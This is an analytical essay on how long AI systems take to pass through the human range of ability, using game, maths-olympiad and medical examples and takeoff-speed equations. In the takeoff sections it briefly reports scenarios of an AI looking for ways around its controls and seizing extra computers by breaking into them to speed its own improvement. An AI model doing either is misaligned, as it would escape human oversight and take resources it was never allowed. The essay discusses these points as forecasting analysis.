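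The other dates involve more judgement. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A version from that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The start date is a guess because early Go programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start to a television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and the end to a match in which Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill.

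StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) says a program could beat a new player as early as 1998, a view he bases on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, though it played the sequel, not the 1998 original. The comparison with humans also depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands. Even after that win, AlphaStar hadn't passed the best players. When it played on the public European servers the following summer, it placed within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it.

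AI Impacts warned that most of its cases are board games, and that machines may cross the human range faster in other tasks. In its one clear example, programs that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020). Grace knew of a few other quick crossings, but regarded the most obvious ones, such as arithmetic, as particularly easy or narrow problems. Quick crossings may also be underrepresented because people hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning, and there is little time to organise one if machines cross the range in a year.

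The width of the human range depends on people's training as much as on the choice of task. Most of the gap between a Go beginner and a professional comes from practice, so the range would be narrower if everyone trained seriously for years. One rough guess is that ten handicap stones would then separate an unusually weak player from the best, and that each doubling in the size of a network like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is worth about one stone. Crossing that range would take ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in size. This requires a lot of hardware, but a company that had been running small experiments could buy it within a year or two.

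### Why similar brains perform so differently

If human brains are nearly identical, it is odd that human performance varies so much. AI Impacts explains this with harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so at any time a population carries a stock of them. In the simplest textbook model, the share of damaged copies of a gene settles at about

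$$q \approx \frac{u}{s}$$

where *u* is the fraction of copies that mutate in each generation and *s* is the fraction of damaged copies that selection removes. Suppose that one copy in 100,000 mutates and that selection removes 1% of the damaged ones. Then one copy in a thousand is damaged. If 5,000 genes affected the brain, with two copies of each, an average person would carry ten damaged copies, and it would be common to meet people with six or fourteen.

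Neither *u* nor *s* depends on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve a brain. People would vary in ability whether intelligence was easy or nearly impossible to improve. As AI Impacts puts it, you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it.

This undercuts Yudkowsky's anatomical argument, because a small difference in design can accompany a large difference in how hard two levels of ability are to reach. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's. That similarity doesn't imply that an AI at the level of the first is nearly at the level of the second. But the reply also weakens the opposite argument. Anyone who concludes from the distance between an average physicist and Einstein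 that AI will need decades to cover it is also inferring engineering effort from differences between people. The crossing times are better evidence than either, because they come from machines that people actually built.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw the crossing times. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he accepted that mutations explain why people vary, but thought they didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He tried several other explanations.

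One explanation is that brains are built for other work. A person who catches a ball solves a hard physics problem within moments, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be very slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly inefficient way, while masters have learned to use more of the brain's computing power. The human range in chess would then be wide because its lower end is close to the worst play possible. Alexander himself raised driving as an objection. Brains ought to be well suited to recognising objects and steering among them, but in 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Driverless taxis have since gone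 into commercial service, so the stall was temporary, though crossing the human range still took time.

He also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. He found it surprising that the average would fall there so often.

Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI improved by a steady four points a year, it would go from mouse to chimpanzee in two and a half years, but would need more than 37 years to go from village idiot to Einstein. He looked for support in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5,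 chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. He didn't know whether to compare these scores by ratio, which makes the step from mouse to chimpanzee larger (five times against three), or by subtraction, which makes the step from chimpanzee to human larger (five units against two).

This explanation also gives some cause for concern. If evolution stretched the range that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He noted that chess programs and cars had not followed this pattern so far.

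*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) distinguishes competence from the ability to learn. Carlsen would easily beat an ordinary adult at chess, but he has played for hours a day since he was five. People who start with the same background and motivation may learn new tasks at fairly similar rates, even if they have already learned very different amounts. AlphaGo, by contrast, needed about a hundred million games to become as good as the champion Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program can therefore match an expert's competence despite needing about two thousand times as many games to learn, a difference that a chart with a single line for "intelligence" can't show.

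### Yudkowsky's reassessment in 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but replied that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also pointed out that he had won a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress. Christiano had given AI a lower chance than Yudkowsky did of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

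Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, which is 65% of 75 years, so by Yudkowsky's count language models were moving through the range far faster. But the percentage depends heavily on the starting date, and in 2025 he did not claim that language models had finished crossing.

Other people disagreed about what Yudkowsky had been wrong about. One reader of the 2008 essay took its point to be that the space of possible intelligence above Einstein is vast, which recent models have no bearing on. The researcher who had welcomed the admission conceded that this was the better reading of the essay. Yudkowsky then said that the researcher didn't need to concede anything. He had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and he had not been thinking about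 the space above Einstein.

The essay's text supports the reader, since it compares brain designs and gives no dates. Many people arrived at the prediction about time by further inferring that a small distance in design means a short wait. In Alexander's version, AI would reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Someone who had worked at MIRI recalled colleagues who expected only days, weeks or months between AI that could do almost no intellectual work and AI that could overpower humanity. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky himself had described a jump in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He did not specify the point in AI's development at which the jump would come, so language models' slower crossing of the human range does not refute his claim, though it does count against using the closeness of human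 brains to predict when the jump will come.

Defenders of the chart had two further replies. The first was that language models learn by imitating people, which might keep them near the human level however wide the human range is. The second was that a model with vast knowledge and mediocre reasoning can pass for a moderately clever person, in which case it was never at the village idiot's point on the line. But the second reply gives up the chart's assumption that one line can hold both people and machines.

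### The Mathematical Olympiad

We can closely follow AI's recent crossing of the human range at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for students under 20. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42, and the organisers publish every contestant's score.

AI started near the bottom. In February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that had proved two problems adapted from past Olympiads. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 on that year's problems, although people first translated the problems into a formal language and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The cut-off for a gold medal was 29, according to Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*. A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35, exactly that year's cut-off for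 gold.

AI models achieved their first perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems. Huawei announced a 100% score in the same week. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that RedNote submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking. An investor gave the problems to four other models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

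Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. The medal cut-offs were 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). New Zealand's team of six finished 57th of 117 countries, with scores between 9 and 25 (*2026 IMO Results*, 2026). Even a contestant who scored 9 is one of the best young mathematicians in New Zealand, and most adults would score zero.

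AI went from one point below gold to level with the best contestants in two years, and from its first isolated proofs to a perfect score in a little over four. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable because the problems are harder in some years, and the gold cut-off ranged from 24 to 35 between 2020 and 2025. But AI improved just as quickly when measured against contestants from the same year. The contest cannot measure how far AI has surpassed the best contestants, because the maximum score is 42.

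This was about a tenth of the time that chess took, but companies put far more money and computing power into language models in those four years than anyone had ever put into chess programs. The crossing may still have taken a great deal of effort, so the shorter time doesn't show that the human range is ten times narrower in mathematics.

### Screening for eye disease

AI crossed the human range much more slowly in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. Doctors diagnose it from photographs. Their sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes they catch, and their specificity is the share of healthy eyes they correctly identify as healthy. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* used a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95% as the average for ophthalmologists.

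The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4% on sensitivity and 83.5% on specificity. It missed fewer sick patients than the doctors did but raised more than three times as many false alarms. In late 2016 a Google program scored 97.5% and 93.4%, matching the eight ophthalmologists it was compared with. None of the programs that Johnson found from the years between had beaten the experts on both measures. Johnson describes the crossing as taking around ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart. Those twenty years cover only the top of the human range, because the first program was already close to expert level.

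In 2016, AI reached the top of the human range at grading clear photographs for diabetic retinopathy, but screening everyone who comes to a clinic also means dealing with unclear ones. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study in Thailand in which a program performed as well as retina specialists while screening patients on the spot. However, between 8% and 39% of the images failed the program's quality thresholds, often because of poor lighting, and a person still has to deal with those cases. Bad internet connections and disrupted routines also caused problems.

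## The chance of finding AI inside the human range

A random draw can easily miss a small region, but a system that improves gradually from below the human range to above it has to pass through that range. So for ability, we can ask how long AI stays in the range as well as how likely it is to land there.

Let *w* be the width of the human range and *v* the speed at which AI's ability rises, so that AI spends a time of *w*/*v* inside the range. If someone picks a date at random from a period of length *T* that contains the whole passage, the probability of finding AI inside the range is

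$$P = \frac{w}{vT}$$

Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year, so they needed about 47 years to cover a human range of 2,000 points. That is two thirds of the 70 years since the first weak programs. If they had improved thirty times as fast, they would have needed about a year and a half, and *P* would have been about 2% for the same human range.

If we spread probability evenly over a scale of ability, the answer depends on whether we count tasks per day or days per task. This formula avoids that problem because changing the scale changes *w* and *v* together and does not change the dates on which AI enters and leaves the human range. But we still have to choose *T*. If AI stays above the human range for ever, we can make *P* as small as we like by extending the period.

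The formula also describes only the best AI at any given time. Weaker programs remain in use, and a phone can still run a Go program that plays like an amateur.

Finally, developers release new versions one at a time, so ability rises in steps. If each step is larger than the width of the human range, AI may skip the range altogether. The chance that some version lands inside it is then roughly the width of the range divided by the size of the step, which makes the outcome much closer to a random draw.

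### Humanville Station

The best-known image of AI passing through the human range is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's train. In a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he described AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach a village idiot. "A few moments later", it has passed the physicist Ed Witten. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom said, and will probably "swoosh right by".

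Bostrom claims that AI will not stop at the human level and that it will pass through it quickly. Chess supports the first claim, because programs improved at almost the same rate after they passed the best human players as before. It counts against the second, because programs took about half a century to get through the human range.

The usual arguments about biology support only the first claim and give no evidence about *v*. The birth canal limits the size of human brains but not of machines, so machine ability need not level off where human ability does. There may be other reasons for AI to slow down near the human level, such as a shortage of training data from anyone better than the best people, but these also need evidence.

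The second claim matters more for planning. If AI takes twenty years to pass through the human range, people will have that long to work with roughly human-level systems and learn from them.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), most of which Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, calls human-equivalent competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space". While the first game still seemed in doubt, he had tweeted that the most surprising outcome would be "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five".

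The players played all five games whatever the score, so nobody could win by a margin of four. He must therefore have meant the number of games won, which makes 3–2 the surprising score. He reasoned that DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until its program seemed barely good enough, so it would be quite a coincidence if the program had made exactly enough progress by then for a nearly even match. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

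How much does this score tell us? Let *p* be AlphaGo's chance of winning each game, and suppose that no game affects the next. There are ten orders in which a player can win three games out of five, so AlphaGo wins 3–2 with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² and loses 3–2 with probability 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³. Added together, these give

$$P(\text{3–2 either way}) = 10p^2(1-p)^2$$

In a 4–1 win, AlphaGo's one loss can come in any of the five games, so

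$$P(\text{4–1 to AlphaGo}) = 5p^4(1-p)$$

| AlphaGo's chance per game | Equivalent Elo lead | 3–2 either way | 4–1 to AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.8 | 241 | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| 0.9 | 382 | 8.1% | 32.8% |
| 0.95 | 512 | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| 0.99 | 798 | 0.1% | 4.8% |

A 4–1 win is most likely from a program that wins four games in five. But an exactly equal player is almost as likely to produce that score as one that wins 95% of the time, so the match is weak evidence for choosing between those two. The absence of a 3–2 score is also weak evidence that the players were unequal, because two equal players would produce some other score three times in eight.

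Suppose that, before the match, Yudkowsky had considered every rating gap equally likely, from 1,000 points in Sedol's favour to 1,000 in AlphaGo's. Averaged over those gaps, and counting wins by either player, the chance of a 3–2 score is about one in seven, of 4–1 a little over one in five, and of 5–0 nearly two in three. So he had good reason to think 3–2 the least likely score. However, the actual 4–1 score was weak evidence for his view, since two equal players produce a 4–1 result, one way or the other, about 31% of the time.

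Later results are much more informative about the program's strength. In January 2017 an improved version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win sixty in a row less than one time in twenty.

### A week in late January

Yudkowsky also wrote that AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you, and that AIs had been about as good as the best human Go players for "a week in late January".

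We can check this against ratings that DeepMind published the following year. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rates four versions of AlphaGo on one Elo scale.

| Version | Result against people or programs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | 3,739 |
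| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

They give no rating for Sedol, but a player who wins one game in five is about 240 points weaker than the opponent, which would put him near 3,500. This fits with *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post that places AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best human players, and so puts those players below 3,685.

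AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Sedol matches, or about 119 a month, and about 112 a month over the next ten months. If it improved steadily between matches, it reached 3,500 around January 2016, about three months after the Fan Hui match in October 2015.

Yudkowsky therefore got the month about right, but a week seems too short. If "roughly as good" means within 100 rating points of Sedol, so that each player's expected score is between 36% and 64%, AlphaGo stayed in that range for about seven weeks. If it means within 200 points, AlphaGo stayed in range for nearly three and a half months. AlphaGo gained about 27 points a week, so a week is right only if each player's expected score had to be between 48% and 52%.

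The month when AlphaGo overtook Sedol is much less certain than the length of the window. They played so few games that Sedol could easily have been a hundred points stronger than AlphaGo or five hundred points weaker. AlphaGo might therefore have overtaken him at any time from the autumn of 2015 to the spring of 2016. The length of the window depends mainly on how fast AlphaGo improved, which was similar before and after the match.

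The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Silver and colleagues based them on games with five seconds per move, and the versions ran on different hardware. Games between programs also tend to exaggerate the differences between them, so the researchers included the results against Fan Hui and Sedol when calculating the ratings. If the gaps are still twice as large as they should be, AlphaGo improved half as fast as the ratings suggest and stayed within 100 points of Sedol for over three months.

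The choice of target matters far more than any of this. Seven weeks is about 11% of the fifteen months from the Fan Hui match to the 60–0 result, and under half a per cent of the thirty years that Go programs took to cross the human range. For nearly all of those thirty years, the best Go program was better than a beginner and worse than a champion. Yudkowsky was right that the best program on a random date would probably not have been Sedol's equal, but it would very probably have been within the human range.

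AI can also pass through the human range much faster within a single training run. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. People used the intermediate versions only for training and evaluation, so they never lived with human-level Go programs during those hours. But the developers could return the finished program to near the human level at any time. When Silver and colleagues switched off its lookahead and had it play the move its network rated most likely, its rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, just below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

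### The Kasparov Window

AlphaGo lost one game of the match, the fourth, after Yudkowsky had posted his essay. He had written that when a professional thinks AlphaGo has made a mistake, the professional is almost certainly wrong. AlphaGo is designed to win by any margin, so its moves can look weak to people who judge a position by visible territory.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo made moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note that this at least partly invalidated the essay. He now thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were real mistakes.

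He named this stage the Kasparov Window, after the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue. A machine is in the window when its play is partly superhuman but has flaws that a person can learn to understand and exploit, sometimes well enough to win. He wrote that the window "may be generally wider than I thought". He thought chess programs had left it years before.

The window weakens his claim that AI is always either far stupider or far smarter than you. A program can be rated much higher than a person and still lose to them in particular positions. How long this lasts depends on how soon developers find and fix the flaws, and a rating does not measure that. Go programs stayed vulnerable for years. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

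The window means that people may be able to compete with a machine for longer than their ratings are close to the machine's. As Yudkowsky pointed out, it doesn't mean that AlphaGo was only slightly better than Sedol.

### The soft takeoff keyhole

So far *v* has been the speed at which human researchers improve AI. If AI takes over that research, the speed will depend on AI's own ability. Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that such a process would either "peter out" or "go FOOM", a joking term for explosive growth. He thought progress was unlikely to stay gradual, because that would require the returns from each improvement to diminish at exactly the right rate.

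In the comments he presented this as one case of a general rule that things tend to end up in the large non-human part of a space of possibilities. He wrote that temperatures at which people can live are rare, since most of the universe is far hotter or far colder, and that an AI would likewise be either too slow to matter or too fast for people to follow.

The comparison works for a place picked at random. But cooling soup passes through every temperature between boiling and room temperature, and the faster it cools, the less time it spends at a comfortable one. To test the keyhole argument, we need an equation for how fast AI moves through the human range.

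*Hard Takeoff* uses the equation for compound interest, in which growth is proportional to the current level. A more general version is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

Here *I* is the AI's ability, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* is how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If *k* is below 1, ability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *k* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and ability always takes the same time to double. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability in the equation reaches infinity after a finite time, though physical limits would stop a real system before then.

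Suppose the top of the human range is *R* times the bottom, and set *I* to 1 at the bottom. For any *k* other than 1, the time needed to cross the range is

$$t = \frac{R^{1-k}-1}{(1-k)c}$$

When *k* = 1, growth is exponential and the time taken is ln(*R*)/*c*. The table uses invented values, *R* = 10 and *c* = 0.23 a year, chosen so that this time is ten years.

| *k* | Years to cross the human range | Further time until the equation reaches infinity |
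|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | never |
| 0.5 | 19 | never |
| 0.9 | 11 | never |
| 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | 9 | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 4 | 5 months |
| 3 | 2 | 8 days |

In the middle column, the crossing takes between two and forty years for every *k* from 0 to 3, and nothing special happens near 1. *k* must be exactly 1 for the doubling time to stay constant for ever, but not for AI to pass through the human range, because that range is finite.

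Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the range is wide. With *R* = 100,000, a *k* of 0.5 gives a crossing time of about 2,700 years, while a *k* of 2 still gives a little over four years. Low values of *k* then amount to petering out, at least if the AI gets no help from people. Even so, a *k* of 1 gives fifty years, and the crossing time falls below a year only if *k* is above 5.

The last column is more favourable to Yudkowsky than the middle one. With a *k* of 3, AI takes two years to cross the human range and then goes from the top of that range to infinity in eight days. AI could therefore cross the human range slowly and still explode just afterwards.

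The width of a band of *k* also depends on the units of ability. If we measure ability by the square of *I*, a *k* of 3 becomes 2 and a *k* of 0 becomes 0.5, although every date stays the same. A high enough power brings all the values in the table as close to 1 as we like. So even if human timescales required a narrow band of *k*, that alone would not make them improbable.

### Pace and delay

The other number in the equation, *c*, matters at least as much. If *c* were 100 times larger, every time in the table would be 100 times shorter. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised this objection to the original equation, calling the choice between fizzling and exploding a false dichotomy because the growth rate can take any value. He asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate it.

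Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), with an example from physics that shows how much the pace can vary. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because 0.6% of them came out after a delay. Without that delay, the same multiplier would have doubled the number every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

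For AI, the equivalent delay is the time between finding an improvement and having a better system that can look for the next one. If this takes months of training, growth will be slower than if the AI can edit its own code.

The reactor also shows that people can hit a narrow target on purpose. Fermi had to keep the multiplier between 1 and about 1.006 for the delayed neutrons to slow the reaction, and he did so by pulling out a control rod a few inches at a time. Yudkowsky warned against relying on this kind of control for AI, because Fermi understood uranium far better than anyone understands AI, and because an AI might look for ways around its controls, which uranium doesn't do.

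In the same paper, he set out three positions on what an AI gains by working to improve itself. In the "fizzle", the easy discoveries run out and AI stalls. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In the "explosion", growth far outpaces anything in human history, because an AI could use its gains to build itself a bigger and faster brain, which people have never been able to do with the gains from farming or science. He favoured the explosion but described the size of the gains as an open problem, which is more cautious than the keyhole argument.

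*Hard Takeoff* itself contains a better argument for a fast passage, one that doesn't depend on a keyhole. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might suddenly get hold of far more computers, by renting or breaking into them. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve ten times as fast. In the equation, this is a jump in *c*, which shortens the passage whatever the value of *k*.

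### Mediocre self-improvement

Other critics questioned whether the equation applies to AI. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* observed that people will do all the work of improving AI at first, perhaps for many years, which ties progress to a human timescale during the period in dispute. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a program at 25% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only twice before it needs better hardware. A passage on the same page calls the use of schematic differential equations "horrifically bad". That criticism also applies to the table above, which can show that the keyhole argument doesn't follow from the equation but can't predict how AI will develop.

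Paul Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, he expects companies to make any easy change that would greatly improve their products, so large gains will seldom go unused. From this he predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

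The growth equation can test how special the conditions for his prediction are. If *I* stands for world output, each doubling takes half as long as the last when *k* is 2, and a quarter as long when *k* is 3. A four-year doubling can therefore finish before a one-year doubling begins for every *k* below 3. This range is broad, which fits a remark by Christiano and the researcher Buck Shlegeris. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects Yudkowsky's statements of the argument, paraphrases them from memory as saying that mathematical models of AI progress typically produce a soft takeoff. A sudden jump in *c* could still break the pattern.

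Gradual progress can also be fast. The summary of the debate gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Although the growth is smooth, the AI crosses most of the human range in that one year. Christiano's argument makes it less likely that AI will skip the range, but leaves open how long AI will stay there.

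### Returns to AI research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate the returns that Yudkowsky had left open. It considers AI that can do all the work of AI research with a fixed stock of computer chips. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement. If software improves faster than research effort grows, AIs that improve their own software will gain more than enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of discoveries. In the equation above, this means that *k* is greater than 1.

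Forethought concludes that software probably improves faster. For language models, it estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every six months. This is a compromise between eight months for training, which leaves out some improvements, and about four months for running the models, which includes some savings from cheaper hardware. Systems could then become far better within months of full automation.

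The rough guess about Go put ten doublings of network size between an unusually weak trained player and the best. If better software alone provided the equivalent of one doubling every six months, AI would take five years to cross that range. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast, it would take six months.

Forethought thinks two obstacles will slow progress. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new system may take months. More efficient experiments and shorter training runs could plausibly overcome these obstacles, in its view. The estimate for *k* also relies on the number of human researchers, a crude measure of research effort. And the feedback becomes complete only once AI can do all of the research, by which time AI may have crossed much of the human range at the slower, human pace.

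### Research automation and pretraining loss in 2026

AI that is mediocre at AI research now exists, as Christiano predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". It can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

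*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

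These figures allow a rough estimate of *w*/*v* for one kind of work. On the shorter tasks, the odds of success (successes per failure) nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. Going from 10% success to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81. At the same pace, this would take about two and a half years for the shorter tasks and two years for the longer ones. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, the passage should be shorter. People fail at some of these tasks too, so 90% may be above or below the human level.

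Two and a half years is far longer than Bostrom's "few moments" and far shorter than the half-century for chess.

There is also evidence that *v* itself has changed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

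If this pace applied to overall ability, AI would cross any given range in a seventh of the time. But nobody knows which stretch of pretraining loss corresponds to the human range, so we have no value of *w* to divide by the new speed. A small improvement in prediction could mean a large gain at one task and none at another.

The acceleration could also come from a backlog of human research and computing power rather than from AI improving itself. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused computing power all at once. If so, the fast pace should end when the backlog runs out. AI could still move a long way through the human range before then, since nine months at the new pace lower the loss as much as five years at the old one.

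## Human-level ability as a profile of many abilities

An AI can be within the human range at drawing, above it at arithmetic and below it at remembering what somebody told it last week. Describing such a system requires an ability profile, which records its level in each ability separately, rather than a single scale.

With several abilities, "human-level" can refer to two regions of very different sizes. One is a box containing the systems whose every ability lies within the human range, from weak human performers to the best. The other is the at-least-human region, where every ability is at or above the bottom of that range, with no upper limit. On a chart of two abilities, the box is a rectangle, and the at-least-human region extends indefinitely upwards and to the right from the rectangle's lower left corner.

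People who talk about human-level AI often mean the unbounded region, as AI Impacts does. It also considered a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", for a machine with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It found this hard to define, because a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a worker. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* uses "par-human" for a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and calls "human-level" a more confusing name.

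The choice matters because the box can be a tiny target while the at-least-human region is a large one.

### Ten abilities

Suppose a future AI has ten abilities, and that each has a 10% chance of being below the human range, a 20% chance of being within it and a 70% chance of being above it. If the ten are independent, the chance that the AI is in the box is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. The chance that it is in the at-least-human region is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is more than three million times as large.

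If the ten abilities are perfectly correlated, they are all below the human range, all within it or all above it. The chance of landing in the box is then 20%, and the chance of landing in the at-least-human region is 90%.

Real abilities fall somewhere between these extremes. The table below keeps the same chances for each ability but varies the correlation between abilities, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. It assumes that each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair has the same correlation.

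| Correlation | All ten within the human range | All ten at least human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 52,000 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6,600 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,500 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 160 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 12% | 87% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% |

Correlation between abilities makes a system far more likely to land in the box, but still unlikely to do so until the correlation is nearly perfect. At a correlation of 0.8, an ability typically differs from the system's general level by about 0.45 standard deviations. The human range in this example is only 0.76 standard deviations wide, so at least one of the ten abilities nearly always falls outside it. A wider range would raise the probability. If each ability had a 50% chance of falling within the range, ten independent abilities would all do so about one time in a thousand.

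Using ten abilities is also a choice. The best-known profile of AI abilities has ten components, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces to a list of 16 broad human abilities. The profile's designers dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. With 16 independent abilities, the chance of landing in the box would be about one in 150 billion, but splitting one ability into two that always go together would not change the chance. So the size of the box depends less on the number of abilities than on how closely they are related.

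### Correlations between benchmark scores

Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers often measure this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, that sum typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

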